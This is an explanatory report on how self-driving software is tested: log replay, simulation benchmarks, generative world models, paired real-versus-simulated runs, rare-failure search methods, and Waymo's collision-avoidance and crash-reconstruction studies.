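DriveJudge, the researchers' own system, did best by using an AI model to decide which rules matter in a scene and ordinary code to apply them. GPT-5.4 still classified about 77% of the clips correctly, but approving every clip would have done as well. A company that reports only its evaluator's overall accuracy could therefore hide the fact that the evaluator can't find any failures. OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models, and a company with its own data may do much better, but Waymo's accounts give no comparable figures for the Critic.

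Tesla publishes more numbers, but they do not isolate the effect of its data collection. According to Tesla's *Article 39*, a 2026 submission to European regulators, automatic emergency braking activated 74–84% less often with FSD than when people drove Teslas with active safety features. Tesla acknowledges that it could not control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the complexity of the situation, all of which may affect when drivers switch FSD on. Counting emergency braking can also miss the software's failures, because a car that does not notice a hazard may not brake for it.

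Two of the former labellers told Reuters that some behaviours improved with each update while others got worse. One recalled that the miles between driver interventions rose and fell with no consistent improvement. Reuters did not see the videos the labellers described, and Tesla did not answer its detailed questions.

Waymo could test the Critic more directly by comparing its flags with driving errors reported independently. If riders and police reported 200 genuine driving errors and the Critic had already flagged 150 of them, it would be missing about a quarter of the errors that people notice. An outside auditor could make that comparison using only the reports and the Critic's dated flags, without access to the neural networks.

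## Replay and simulation, and how far they match the road

After retraining the software on a failure, engineers test the new version on recordings, then in simulation, then on real hardware connected to a simulator, then in a car on a closed track, and finally in traffic. Each step is more realistic than the last, but also slower and more expensive, so companies run most of their tests on computers. They need to know how often the results match what the car would do on the road. *Mind the Gap!* (2021), a comparison of virtual and physical testing, called this an open question.

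### Log replay

In log replay, engineers feed recorded camera, radar and lidar data to the software and note what it detects and plans to do. A test needs only computing time, and every version of the software gets the same input. Like shadow mode, replay is better for testing perception than decisions. It also covers only the conditions in which the company collected the data, as Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open-Source Autonomous Driving System Analysis*.

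Replay becomes unreliable once the software would have driven differently from the test driver. Suppose a test car is approaching a stopped lorry at 15 metres a second (about 34 miles an hour), with another car 20 metres behind at the same speed. Two seconds into the recording, the test driver brakes at 3 metres per second squared. The driver behind brakes equally hard one second later and stops 5 metres short of the test car.

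The new software detects the lorry sooner and brakes at the start of the recording. After two seconds, a car driven by it would have travelled 24 metres and slowed to 9 metres a second. But the recording shows the view from 30 metres down the road, from a car that has not slowed. The software is responding to a situation it would have avoided, and it may call for emergency braking that would not have been needed on the road.

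Engineers can partly correct this by letting a simulator move the test car as the software commands, while everyone else follows their recorded paths. In this example, the software's improvement leads to a simulated crash, because the car behind keeps going at full speed for three seconds, as it did in the recording. By then it is 6.5 metres from the test car and closing at 9 metres a second, and it hits about 0.7 seconds later. A real driver with the same reactions would have braked a second after the test car did, and again stopped 5 metres short.

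Replayed traffic can also make a dangerous manoeuvre look safe. If the software cuts in closely ahead of another vehicle, that vehicle carries on along its recorded path, whereas a real driver might brake suddenly or swerve.

### Replay with altered data

Engineers can also edit a recording before they replay it. They might darken the images, add rain, insert a pedestrian or remove one sensor's data. If they change only one thing and the output changes, they know the cause.

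Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), from Toyota and the University of North Texas, used this method in *Beyond the Benchmark* to find a shortcut in a planner, the part of the software that chooses the car's path and speed. They kept the camera images fixed, changed only the car's acceleration reading, and found that the planner was slowing down because of that reading instead of the scene. In recordings of human driving, the reading shows whether the driver has begun to brake, so in ordinary replay this planner would have appeared to brake at the right moments. The researchers corrected the problem by removing or scrambling the reading during training.

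Altered images can mislead engineers even when they look convincing. In their October 2026 survey, *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues note that real and synthetic images that look alike can produce different responses inside a neural network. An inserted pedestrian must also reflect lidar pulses and hide whatever is behind them, or data from different sensors will conflict. Even after these edits, the traffic in the recording does not react.

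### Whether scores on recordings predict driving

Researchers call a test open-loop if the software's decisions have no effect on what it receives next. In a closed-loop test, the simulator carries out each decision and works out the new situation. The simulator needs a map, a starting position, and models of the car, its sensors and the other road users. Testers can then measure collisions, progress and comfort over a whole manoeuvre, but an error in any of the models can distort the result.

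Researchers have compared the two kinds of test on public benchmarks, which are standard sets of driving tasks with fixed scoring rules. nuPlan uses 1,300 hours of recorded driving to create 15-second scenarios. It gives the planner the true positions of everything around it, so it does not test perception. Its open-loop score measures how closely a plan matches the human driver's path, and its closed-loop scores measure safety, progress and comfort. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) compared several planners in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, with scores out of 100:

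| Planner | Open-loop | Closed-loop, replayed traffic | Closed-loop, reacting traffic |
|--|--|--|--|
| PDM-Open, learned, ignores other road users | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| Urban Driver, learned | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PlanCNN, learned | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| IDM, simple rules | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed, rules with a choice of paths | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| The recorded human drive | 100 | 94 | 80 |

PDM-Open predicted the human's path best even though it used only the car's own motion and the centre line of its lane, with no information about other road users. In closed loop its small errors accumulated, and in one example it drove off the road. The researchers also cut IDM's maximum acceleration to a tenth of its original value, which raised its open-loop score from 38 to 48 but lowered its score in reacting traffic from 77 to 54.

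Newer open-loop benchmarks check a plan for safety instead of comparing it with the human's path. NAVSIM tests four-second plans against recorded traffic and calculates:

score = NC × DAC × (5 × TTC + 2 × C + 5 × EP) / 12

NC measures whether the car avoids collisions that are its fault, and DAC measures whether it stays in the drivable area. Failing either can reduce the whole score to zero. The terms in brackets are time to collision, comfort and progress along the route.

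Bench2Drive is a closed-loop benchmark with 220 short routes in CARLA, a simulator built on a game engine. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues at Bosch, 2026) uses published results to compare systems' open-loop scores with their driving scores on Bench2Drive. Among seven systems, distance from the human's path was a poor guide to driving score. UniAD had the smallest error but the second-worst driving score. The paper reports a rank correlation of −0.36, where −1 would mean that a smaller error always went with better driving. The seven pairs of scores in its table give about −0.14, and with so few systems neither figure is reliably different from zero.

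NAVSIM did much better. Its rank correlation with Bench2Drive was 0.90 across eight systems, where 1 would mean identical rankings. One exception was SafeDrive, which had the best collision-avoidance figures but came third on NAVSIM and fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly. That explanation is doubtful because the Bench2Drive rules they used here report slow driving separately from the driving score. Repeat runs of the same system can also differ by about five points, enough to swap the ranks of some neighbouring systems.

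The 0.90 measures how well one benchmark predicts another, and neither involves driving on a real road. Bench2Drive is also a poor measure of safety in absolute terms, because a car that hits a pedestrian but finishes its route keeps half its points.

Even a good open-loop score becomes unreliable when engineers train the software to maximise it. Zhu and colleagues tuned an existing planner on a NAVSIM-style score and raised that score from 0.698 to 0.809. In closed-loop simulation, however, the planner's success rate fell from 82.2% to 78.1%, and its collision rate rose from 4.4% to 12.2%. The score covered each whole planned path, but a car follows only the beginning of a plan before making a new one. A plan that starts slightly too fast and slows down later can score well, but the car repeatedly follows the fast part and replans before it reaches the slower part.

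The researchers fixed this by updating the car's speed and position during training based on the planner's actions, while still using the recorded camera images. Over a few seconds, the simulated car stays close enough to the recorded one for the images to remain usable. The success rate rose to 95.2%, with a nineteenth of the computing needed to generate new video for each run. These rates were measured in a simulator that generates video, so they depend on how realistic that simulator is.

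Open-loop scores are still useful for some comparisons. Waymo researchers found that when they gave one type of network more data and computing power, its open-loop errors and closed-loop failures fell together in a regular way. According to Wang and colleagues, this relationship does not hold across different types of network.

### Simulated road users who react

The simplest reacting traffic follows written rules. nuPlan uses the Intelligent Driver Model, or IDM, which also appears in the table as a planner. It sets each vehicle's acceleration by a formula:

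acceleration = a × (1 − (v / v₀)^δ − (s* / s)²)

Here v is the vehicle's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead and s* the gap it should keep. Engineers choose the maximum acceleration, a, and the exponent, δ. The vehicle speeds up to v₀ on an empty road and brakes when the gap becomes too small.

Drivers simulated in this way keep their lane and never look at a phone. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), from nuPlan's developers, warns that the rule-based planner may have an unfair advantage because the traffic around it follows similar rules. The simulated traffic also lowered the score of the recorded human drive, from 94 among replayed vehicles to 80 among IDM vehicles, because the surrounding traffic behaved differently while the human's path stayed the same.

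Learned road users in a simulator imitate recorded traffic. Waymo runs a public contest to compare them, introduced in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023). The paper defines realism as matching the full distribution of human behaviour, because people in the same situation do different things. Entrants receive about one second of recorded traffic and generate 32 versions of the next eight seconds. The score depends on how likely the real outcome was, judging by those versions. If a real car slowed for a junction but did not slow in any of the 32 versions, the model loses points.

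*UniMM* (2025), which describes one such model, lists three groups of measurements: how road users move, how close they come to each other, and whether they stay on the road. The contest combines these into a score between 0 and 1. *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives results from the 2025 contest. Simulated road users that keep a constant speed and direction score 0.399, and the best model in its comparison scores 0.786. The recorded road users score 0.833 rather than 1, so the best model is only 0.047 below real traffic. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports that SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator that does not learn from data, scored 0.653 on the 2024 version.

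A high realism score does not guarantee sensible behaviour. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), the model with the highest score, 0.755, had a higher collision rate and completed fewer of its tasks than the alternatives. Lu and colleagues' model scored 0.715, but in a separate test its simulated road users left the road about twice as often as real ones.

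The contest also covers mostly ordinary traffic, because its recordings contain few crashes. Testers particularly need to know what people do in the second before a collision, and an average over ordinary scenes can hide large errors in that last second.

### Generative world models

Simulated traffic that reacts to the car is enough to test a planner, but testing the whole driving system also requires simulated sensor data. *WorldOcc* (2026) compares three types of simulator. Game engines such as CARLA have reacting traffic, but their images look artificial. Reconstruction simulators rebuild recorded scenes realistically, but have no road users that can learn how to behave. Generative simulators give engineers more freedom by creating new scenes with a neural network, but the academic examples in the comparison do not run in real time. WorldOcc runs in real time, but it simulates which parts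 of space are occupied instead of producing camera images.

In February 2026, Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, a generative simulator that produces matching camera and lidar data. Waymo adapted it from Genie 3, a general model from Google DeepMind that generates interactive three-dimensional scenes. Engineers can control the car's movements and the layout of the road and traffic, and they can change the scene as a whole with a written description. They can change noon to night or put a car-sized tumbleweed in the road. The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have recorded.

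Control over the car's movements addresses the main weakness of replay. If the software takes a new route, the model generates the view from there. Reconstruction methods often fail to do this because the original cameras may never have recorded, for example, the far side of a parked van. Engineers can also ask whether the car could safely have gone ahead when it gave way, but the answer depends on the model's prediction of how other drivers would have responded.

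Waabi, a Canadian developer of driverless lorries, has a simulator called Waabi World. The company reconstructs the shapes, appearance and materials of real objects from lidar and camera recordings, then places the objects in new situations. It runs its entire driving software in these scenes in near real time.

Waymo told Axios that internal benchmarks show its model has "the highest level of realism to date" (*Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world*). Waymo's announcement gives no figures to check this claim against.

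### Real hardware and closed tracks

In hardware-in-the-loop testing, engineers connect a physical part, such as the car's computer, to simulated sensor signals. They can measure how long the computer takes to respond and see what happens when it is overloaded or a part fails. Software that performs well in a data centre may run slower in the car. At 15 metres a second, an extra delay of a tenth of a second means the car travels another 1.5 metres before it brakes. The traffic and sensor signals are still simulated, so these tests can't reveal errors in the models that generate them.

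Engineers can also connect a whole vehicle to the simulator. In *Sim-on-Wheels* (2023), a real car drives among virtual road users. Waabi's *Mixed reality testing pushes the boundaries of AV safety* describes changing the data from a lorry's lidar and cameras as the lorry drives on a track. The lorry can then brake for a simulated pedestrian, which tests its tyres, brakes and onboard software without endangering anyone. The simulator supplies the pedestrian's lidar reflections, so the test can't show whether the lidar would have detected a real pedestrian.

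On a closed track, testers can measure stopping distances on wet tarmac or see how spray affects the sensors. They use dummies for pedestrians, and staff drive the other vehicles to a script. Each test takes time to set up, so a company can run far fewer than in simulation. A dummy on a rail doesn't hesitate at the kerb or make eye contact, so a good result shows more about the car's sensing and braking than about how it deals with people.

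### The reality gap and paired runs

The reality gap is the difference between what happens in a simulation and what happens in the same situation on the road. It may come from inaccuracies in the simulated images, traffic, tyres or timing. If the simulator is more forgiving than reality, engineers gain false confidence because the software passes tests it would fail on the road. They can also waste time on faults that exist only in the simulator if it is too harsh.

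The most direct way to measure the gap is a paired run. Engineers record a drive on a road or track, recreate it in simulation, run the same version of the software and compare the results. Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend publishing all four combinations of passes and failures. Suppose a company runs 1,000 pairs:

| | Passes on the road or track | Fails on the road or track |
|--|--|--|
| Passes in simulation | 965 | 12 |
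| Fails in simulation | 15 | 8 |

Simulation and reality agree in 97.3% of these pairs, but the simulator missed 12 of the software's 20 real failures.

A simulator can also match a real car closely on one measurement and poorly on others from the same runs. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) compares a real car with its simulation during a reversing turn. The maximum angle between the direction the car pointed and the direction it moved was 87.6 degrees in reality and about 85 in simulation. But the simulator gave between 3.5 and 11 times the real sideways acceleration and only about a tenth of the real body roll. Comparing the angle alone would have missed a serious fault in the simulated vehicle.

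Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the reality gap and found that 179 tried to reduce it. But making a simulator more realistic does not show that the remaining gap is small enough. 132 studies compared simulation directly with reality, often using existing recordings instead of new drives. Only 61 reported more than one of four kinds of measurement (sensing, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes), and three reported all four. Eight reported pass or fail rates or how often a driver took over. The survey includes only peer-reviewed work, so companies may have better evidence that they keep private.

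Paired runs can also reduce how much road driving a company needs. Sim2Val, a method mentioned in the survey, uses paired results to improve estimates of performance on the road. In the standard version of this technique, if simulated and real results have a correlation of 0.9 and simulated runs are plentiful, a company needs only about 19% as many road runs for the same precision. The correlation has to hold for the outcome being measured, because a simulator that predicts speed accurately may still predict collisions poorly. The company also has to check the correlation again after a major change to the software or the simulator.

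### What Waabi's 99.7% measures

Waabi has published the best-known result from paired runs. In *Simulator realism*, its founder and chief executive, Urtasun (2025), reports a realism score of 99.7% for Waabi World. The company recreates a recorded scene, including the weather and the other vehicles, and lets the simulated lorry drive on from there with the same software as the real one. It then compares the two paths:

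realism score = (1 − average relative distance) × 100

Urtasun explained the figure in TTNews' *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results*. When a lorry travels 30 metres at motorway speed, the simulator predicts positions to within 10 centimetres. Waabi compares thousands of runs lasting about 20 seconds each, because no simulator can reproduce complex traffic for long. The published examples are lane changes, merges and a motorway exit, with scores from 99.0% to 99.8%.

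Comparing the same scene in simulation and on the road gives better evidence than comparing overall statistics. As Urtasun argues, a simulated lorry and a real one might brake hard equally often but for different reasons, the real one reacting to bits of tyre on the motorway and the simulated one to pedestrians who aren't there. Comparing them scene by scene reveals the difference.

The average can still hide serious errors. If 99 runs in 100 differed by 0.1% and the other by 20%, the overall score would still be 99.7%. A lorry travelling at 30 metres a second covers 600 metres in 20 seconds, so a 20% error is 120 metres, which could determine whether the lorry stops for an obstacle. In a near miss, an error of just 10 centimetres can be the difference between a pass and a collision. Long stretches of steady motorway driving also raise the average, because they are easy to predict.

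Jamie Shotton, chief scientist at the British developer Wayve, told TTNews that the match was "a strong result" but that its significance was unclear without technical details. Waabi could resolve much of that uncertainty by publishing the worst runs and the number of real failures that the simulator reproduced. Still, its competitors do not publish similar measurements, according to Axios.

### Events the simulator has never seen

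Engineers need simulation most for rare events, where they have the least real driving to check it against. A company can compare a simulated lane change with thousands of real ones, but it can't do that for a tornado or an elephant in the road, both of which Waymo presents as examples of what its World Model can simulate.

Waymo argues that Genie 3 can generate situations Waymo's cars have never recorded because it learned from an extremely large and varied collection of videos. This is a good reason to expect convincing images, but a weaker reason to trust the lidar data, because ordinary videos contain no lidar measurements and Waymo had to train the model further to produce them. Even if an image of an elephant is convincing, the simulated animal may not move realistically when a car approaches.

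Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of autonomous systems, told Axios, "You have AI talking to AI. Where's the ground truth?" Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, warned that using simulated data both to build and validate these models would lead to deaths. Waymo responded by pointing to its low crash rate, which is evidence about its cars in the situations they have driven in so far, but only indirect evidence about its simulator.

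Engineers could test part of Waymo's argument by withholding data. They could remove every recording of horses from the simulator's training data, generate scenes with horses, and compare how the car's software responds to generated and real scenes. They would also have to remove horses from the videos used to train the underlying model, which may be impractical. If the software responded similarly to both, that would support trusting generated scenes of similar animals, but would give much less support for trusting generated floods or tornadoes.

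Agreement between simulators does not imply agreement with reality, as Lambertenghi and colleagues point out. Repeating a test in one simulator is even weaker evidence of realism, because it reduces random variation but leaves any error in the model unchanged. For example, if generated elephants are always easier to detect than real ones, a million successful runs will not reveal the difference.

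A learned simulator can help engineers find faults before anyone has answered these questions. If the car hits a simulated elephant, they can check whether the scene was plausible and look for the cause, and a false alarm only wastes their time. But the company needs separate evidence that the simulation was realistic before it can count avoiding the elephant towards a claim of safety.

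## Searching for rare failures

Engineers can run a dangerous situation in a simulator as often as they like, but first they have to choose which ones to run. Random simulated driving is almost as uneventful as real driving, so companies build tests around scenarios, which are short sequences of events, such as a car pulling out of a driveway in front of the vehicle under test.

### Where scenarios come from

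Engineers define a scenario at three levels of detail, which the German research project PEGASUS introduced. A functional scenario describes the situation in words, as in the driveway example. A logical scenario adds parameters with ranges, such as an approach speed of 20 to 40 miles an hour and a gap of one to four seconds. A concrete scenario fixes every value, so engineers can repeat exactly the same test.

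*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo collected test scenarios for its driverless services in San Francisco and central Phoenix. Engineers listed combinations of road users, positions and manoeuvres, and deleted those that could not lead to a conflict. They then checked the list against crash databases. Police reports contain little detail about the seconds before a crash, so the engineers also used dashcam video and recordings from studies of ordinary drivers.

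According to Waymo's driving logs, its cars were 50 times more likely to meet more than 20 pedestrians within ten seconds in San Francisco, one of its new cities, than in Chandler, the Phoenix suburb where the driverless service began. Engineers therefore added scenarios in which someone breaks out of a crowd into the road. They also added one in which a person jumps from the back of a double-parked delivery lorry.

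The number of concrete scenarios quickly becomes unmanageable. A single logical scenario with ten parameters, each with ten possible values, has ten billion versions. At one second per test, 10,000 computers would need about 12 days to run them all. Waymo instead tests only representative versions. If a car pulls out into the nearest lane, for example, it probably doesn't matter whether the road has three lanes or five. But a neural network may react to details that engineers consider irrelevant, so Waymo separately tests how well its sensors and software recognise different kinds of object.

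### What a coverage claim means

Coverage is the share of items on a list, such as a program's functions, that the tests have exercised, so its usefulness depends on what is listed. *SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested the planner in Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. The tests ran 83.63% of the planner's functions and reached 63.22% of the possible outcomes of the decisions in its code. Such figures help engineers find code that no test has run. They are much less useful for a neural network, which performs nearly the same calculations whether or not it recognises a pedestrian.

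Counting scenarios can be misleading too. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a set of 52 scenarios, only four of which were distinct. The other 48 differed only in objects that did not affect how the car should drive, though such variations may still be useful for testing perception.

Cavaleri and colleagues measure test coverage by how other vehicles, traffic lights and signs change a car's planned path. They record the direction and size of each change on a grid and search for scenarios that fill more of it. Their simulations contain several automated cars, because two cars that can each avoid a scripted vehicle may still collide with each other.

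Waymo checked its list of scenarios against events it had not used to create the list. Its engineers reviewed 419 cases in which a test driver took over and a simulation showed that the car would otherwise have collided after another road user made a surprising move. The existing scenarios did not cover 106 of these cases, or 25%. Nearly half of those 106 involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unfamiliar ways. Waymo added the missing scenarios, but it would need a new set of events to find out how complete the enlarged list was.

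### The cost of waiting for a one-in-a-million failure

The simplest way to estimate a failure rate in simulation is to draw the conditions at random, as often as they occur on the road, and count the failures. Statisticians call this Monte Carlo simulation. If the software fails with a small probability p in each run, the typical error after n runs, as a fraction of the true rate, is:

relative error ≈ 1 / √(n × p)

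Engineers need to observe about 100 failures to estimate a failure rate with a 10% error. If the software fails once in a million runs, that takes about 100 million runs.

Running hundreds of millions of simulations is feasible in a very simple simulator. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) reports about 800 million runs of a car crossing a junction, which took three weeks and produced 5,020 failures. Commercial software runs far more slowly. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) reports that 2,000 runs of a planner for driverless lorries took over 26 hours. At that speed, 100 million runs in sequence would take about 150 years.

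The commercial planner did not crash in any of its 2,000 runs, whereas a simple rule-based driver crashed in 40.1% of its runs. This shows that the commercial planner is much better, but at 95% confidence it only rules out a crash rate above about 1 in 670 runs.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by making dangerous conditions more common in the simulation than on the road. Engineers then give each failure a weight that corrects for this:

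estimated failure probability = (1 / n) × Σ f(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Here xᵢ stands for the conditions in run i, and f is 1 if the car fails and 0 if it doesn't. The probability of those conditions is p on the road and q in the test. Engineers choose q, which they call the proposal distribution.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van on 1 trip in 500, and low sun dazzles the camera on 1 trip in 1,000. If these events are independent, they coincide on 2 trips in a million. The car hits the pedestrian on half of those trips, so the true crash probability is 1 in a million per trip.

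In the test, engineers make each event happen on half of the trips, so both happen on a quarter of them. Each crash has a weight of 0.000002 / 0.25, or 0.000008. In 1,000 runs the engineers can expect about 125 crashes, which gives an estimate of 125 × 0.000008 / 1,000, or one in a million. They need about 700 runs for a 10% error, instead of 100 million.

The method can give a badly wrong estimate if engineers don't know about one of the ways the car fails. Suppose the car also hits cyclists who ride out of an alley the wrong way, on three trips in a million. The true crash probability is then four in a million. Because the engineers have not made these cyclists more common, there is a 99.7% chance that 1,000 runs will include no such crash. The estimate will then be about one in a million, a quarter of the true figure, yet it will look precise. If one cyclist crash does occur, it has a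 weight of 1 and raises the estimate to about one in a thousand, which is 250 times too high.

If the proposal distribution leaves out cyclists entirely, no number of extra runs will correct the estimate. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), a paper on language models that uses the same statistics, calls this problem under-coverage.

Another method, subset simulation, splits a rare event into a series of more common ones. Engineers might estimate how often the car comes within five metres of a pedestrian, how often the gap then shrinks to under one metre, and how often those cases end in a collision. If each probability is 1 in 100, the probability of a collision is one in a million, and engineers can estimate it with far fewer runs than they would need to measure it directly.

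### Adaptive stress testing

Engineers often want to find a failure before they know how likely it is. In adaptive stress testing, a program uses reinforcement learning to find disturbances, such as sensor errors or the movements of other road users, that cause a crash in simulation. A penalty for unlikely disturbances steers it towards the most likely route to a failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) demonstrated the method on a system that prevents aircraft collisions. It also described a version that looks for failures in one system that do not occur in another, which engineers could use to find regressions between software releases.

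The method needs no access to the driving software's internal workings. However, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, found that it tends to produce crashes that no driver could have avoided and to find the same type of failure repeatedly. They found a wider range of failures by adding knowledge about driving to the rewards.

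Warner and colleagues made the first test of this method on a commercial planner, in a study supported by the lorry developer Torc Robotics. A car cut in ahead of a simulated lorry while the program added errors to the lorry's estimate of the car's position. They compared it with diffusion-based failure sampling, in which a generative network repeatedly retrains on the most dangerous errors found so far. After 1,000 training runs each, the two methods gave very different results:

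| Method | Test runs | Runs with a crash | Average log-probability of the errors |
|--|--|--|--|
| Random simulation | 2,000 | 0% | No crashes |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 3% | −1,491 |

A log-probability closer to zero means a more likely sequence of errors. Adaptive stress testing was much better at causing crashes, but it relied on far less likely errors, and its crashes followed similar patterns. Diffusion-based sampling found only nine crashes, but they were more varied and more plausible. In four of them, the lorry could not physically have braked hard enough to avoid the crash, so Warner and colleagues attributed only the other five to the planner.

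The program was trained to cause crashes, so the 94.6% is not an estimate of how often the lorry would crash. The researchers assumed the largest sensor errors that a safety specification might allow, instead of measuring those of a real sensor. They reasoned that a sensor within the specification should do at least as well.

The crashes still helped with diagnosis. The researchers grouped the errors into three typical patterns, and replaying these patterns caused crashes again. Errors in the distance to the car ahead mattered more than sideways errors, so engineers would know which measurement to improve first.

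### Search-based fuzzing

Fuzzing finds software bugs by running a program on many altered inputs. A fuzzer for driving software changes the other road users in a scenario, runs the scenario and scores how dangerous the result is. It keeps the most dangerous versions and alters them again.

Kim and colleagues studied Apollo's code to find out how its planner switches between situations such as following a lane and turning at traffic lights. They combined these switches with 32 types of behaviour by other vehicles. Their fuzzer looked for collisions and for cases where the car got stuck or failed to complete its route. It ran 20,635 tests and found 520 hazardous behaviours, which the researchers traced by hand to 15 root causes. They wrote fixes for four of these causes, and the problems disappeared without apparent side effects.

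The 15 causes are a better measure of what the search achieved than the 520 failures, because a fuzzer can produce hundreds of similar failures from one bug, and fixing that bug may remove them all.

*Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025) describes a program that looks for near misses in simulations that ended safely. It cuts out the few seconds around each one and reruns them with small changes, such as a different vehicle or steering angle. Near misses are a good starting point because a small change may turn one into a crash. The program found 38% more failures than an existing method of predicting them, and more than twice as many as choosing moments at random.

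### Dense reinforcement learning

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues tried to find failures efficiently while also estimating how often they happen. They built simulated traffic from recordings of ordinary driving, then trained a neural network to decide when a nearby vehicle should make a dangerous move.

Reinforcement learning works poorly here because almost every moment of driving is safe, and the network learns very little from safe moments. The researchers removed these moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together, which is why they called the method dense. They used importance weights to correct for the extra danger, so the estimated crash rate should on average match the rate in the original simulated traffic.

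They then tested a real automated vehicle among simulated traffic on a highway test track and an urban one. The method made the evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. If that gain applied to RAND's 275 million miles, the distance would shrink to between 2,750 and 275,000 miles.

The gain does not carry over so directly, because the estimate is only as accurate as the traffic model. If the original recordings contained too few drivers running red lights, the importance weights would reproduce that error in the estimate.

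*Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024), a later paper by two of the researchers, describes the wider problem. A traffic scene has so many variables that dangerous combinations are extremely rare, which makes training difficult as well as testing. Researchers have since used dense learning to improve the driving software. University of Michigan Engineering (2026) reports that training on near misses as well as crashes improved a vehicle's safety performance by 90% in tests at Mcity, the university's test track. That is a large gain, but a test-track result does not show how much the crash rate would fall in ordinary traffic.

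### Waymo's collision avoidance tests

Waymo instead uses a fixed set of scenarios in which another road user does something surprising and the car has to brake or swerve urgently. It compares its software with NIEON (short for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), a computer model of a human driver who is never drunk, tired or distracted and so is more consistent than any real driver.

Waymo based the model's response times on recordings of drivers who were watching the road. The model responds faster to a sudden hazard than to one that becomes clear gradually. It then brakes at up to 8.3 metres per second squared. Waymo simulates braking alone, braking while swerving left and braking while swerving right, and uses whichever turns out best, although a human driver would have to choose without knowing the outcome.

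The set for San Francisco and central Phoenix contained more than 13,000 scenarios, 48% of them involving pedestrians or cyclists. Waymo divided them into 35 groups by type of conflict and road user. To pass, the software had to do at least as well as NIEON in every group, on both the number of collisions and the number likely to cause serious injury, so good results with cars could not make up for poor results with pedestrians. Waymo also gave NIEON faster responses in scenarios with pedestrians and cyclists, which made those tests stricter.

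Kusano and colleagues report that the software passed but don't give the margin. They argue that a fixed set of scenarios lets engineers compare releases, which is difficult if an adaptive search creates different tests each time. But a fixed set can't reveal failures in scenarios it doesn't include, so Waymo also looks for new failures by other methods, such as running new software on old driving logs.

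NIEON is a demanding standard for emergency reactions, but it does not test how well the car avoids emergencies. The model takes over from Waymo's software once a conflict begins, with the car at the speed and position the software chose. If the software approached a crossing too fast, both the software and the model might hit a pedestrian, and the comparison would not count the excess speed against Waymo.

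One Waymo release had more simulated collisions with pedestrians than the previous release because it braked early instead of passing close by. Because NIEON shares the software's approach, the change also altered when NIEON began to react, so it had more collisions too. Waymo judged the new behaviour more cautious and accepted it, since the software still met the standard. Engineers therefore need to examine individual scenarios as well as scores before they approve a release.

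### Reconstructing fatal crashes in Chandler

Waymo also applied NIEON to real crashes. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) is the formally published version of a study that Waymo first released in 2022. The study began with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler between 2008 and 2017. An outside engineering firm reconstructed 91 of them from police reports, photographs and other records, without knowing that the work was for Waymo.

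The researchers put Waymo's software in place of the human drivers, but left out vehicles that differed too much from its cars and roads where it did not operate. This left 72 crashes. In some of them the software could replace either driver, so there were 91 simulations:

| Driver replaced by Waymo's software | Simulations | Crashes avoided |
|--|--|--|
| The one whose surprising action began the conflict | 52 | 52 |
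| The one who had to respond | 39 | 32 |

The first result mainly shows that the software did not repeat the human driver's mistake, such as crossing into another lane. In three of the seven remaining crashes, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind. In the other four, a vehicle turned left across the Waymo car's path at a junction.

In 20 of the 39 cases where Waymo's software had to respond, it avoided the crash without an emergency manoeuvre, for example by slowing down early. Scanlon and colleagues could compare the software with the NIEON model in 16 emergencies. The software prevented 12 crashes and NIEON prevented 10. The software reduced the estimated risk of serious injury by 93%, compared with 84% for NIEON.

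A difference of two crashes is too small to measure Waymo's advantage precisely. But Waymo's software had a lower injury risk in all six crashes that NIEON failed to prevent, mainly because it reacted earlier. In three of them, NIEON had not begun to brake or swerve before impact.

The study gives good evidence that the software could have prevented many deaths in Chandler. It can't show how many new deaths the software might cause, because every case came from a human driver's crash. If the software sometimes mistook a white lorry for the sky, a mistake people seldom make, the Chandler records would probably contain no crash that tested for this.

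### Why finding failures does not give a failure rate

Stanford AI Lab distinguishes between finding any failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure. Fuzzing is mainly for the first task and adaptive stress testing for the second, while importance sampling can do the third.

A car that passes 9,999 of 10,000 scenarios has a pass rate of 99.99%, regardless of how often the scenario it fails occurs on the road. The car is extremely dangerous if that scenario arises every 10,000 miles, but the failure may matter much less if the scenario arises once in 100 million miles. Waymo's collision avoidance tests deliberately don't weight scenarios by how often they occur, so their results can't be converted into a crash rate.

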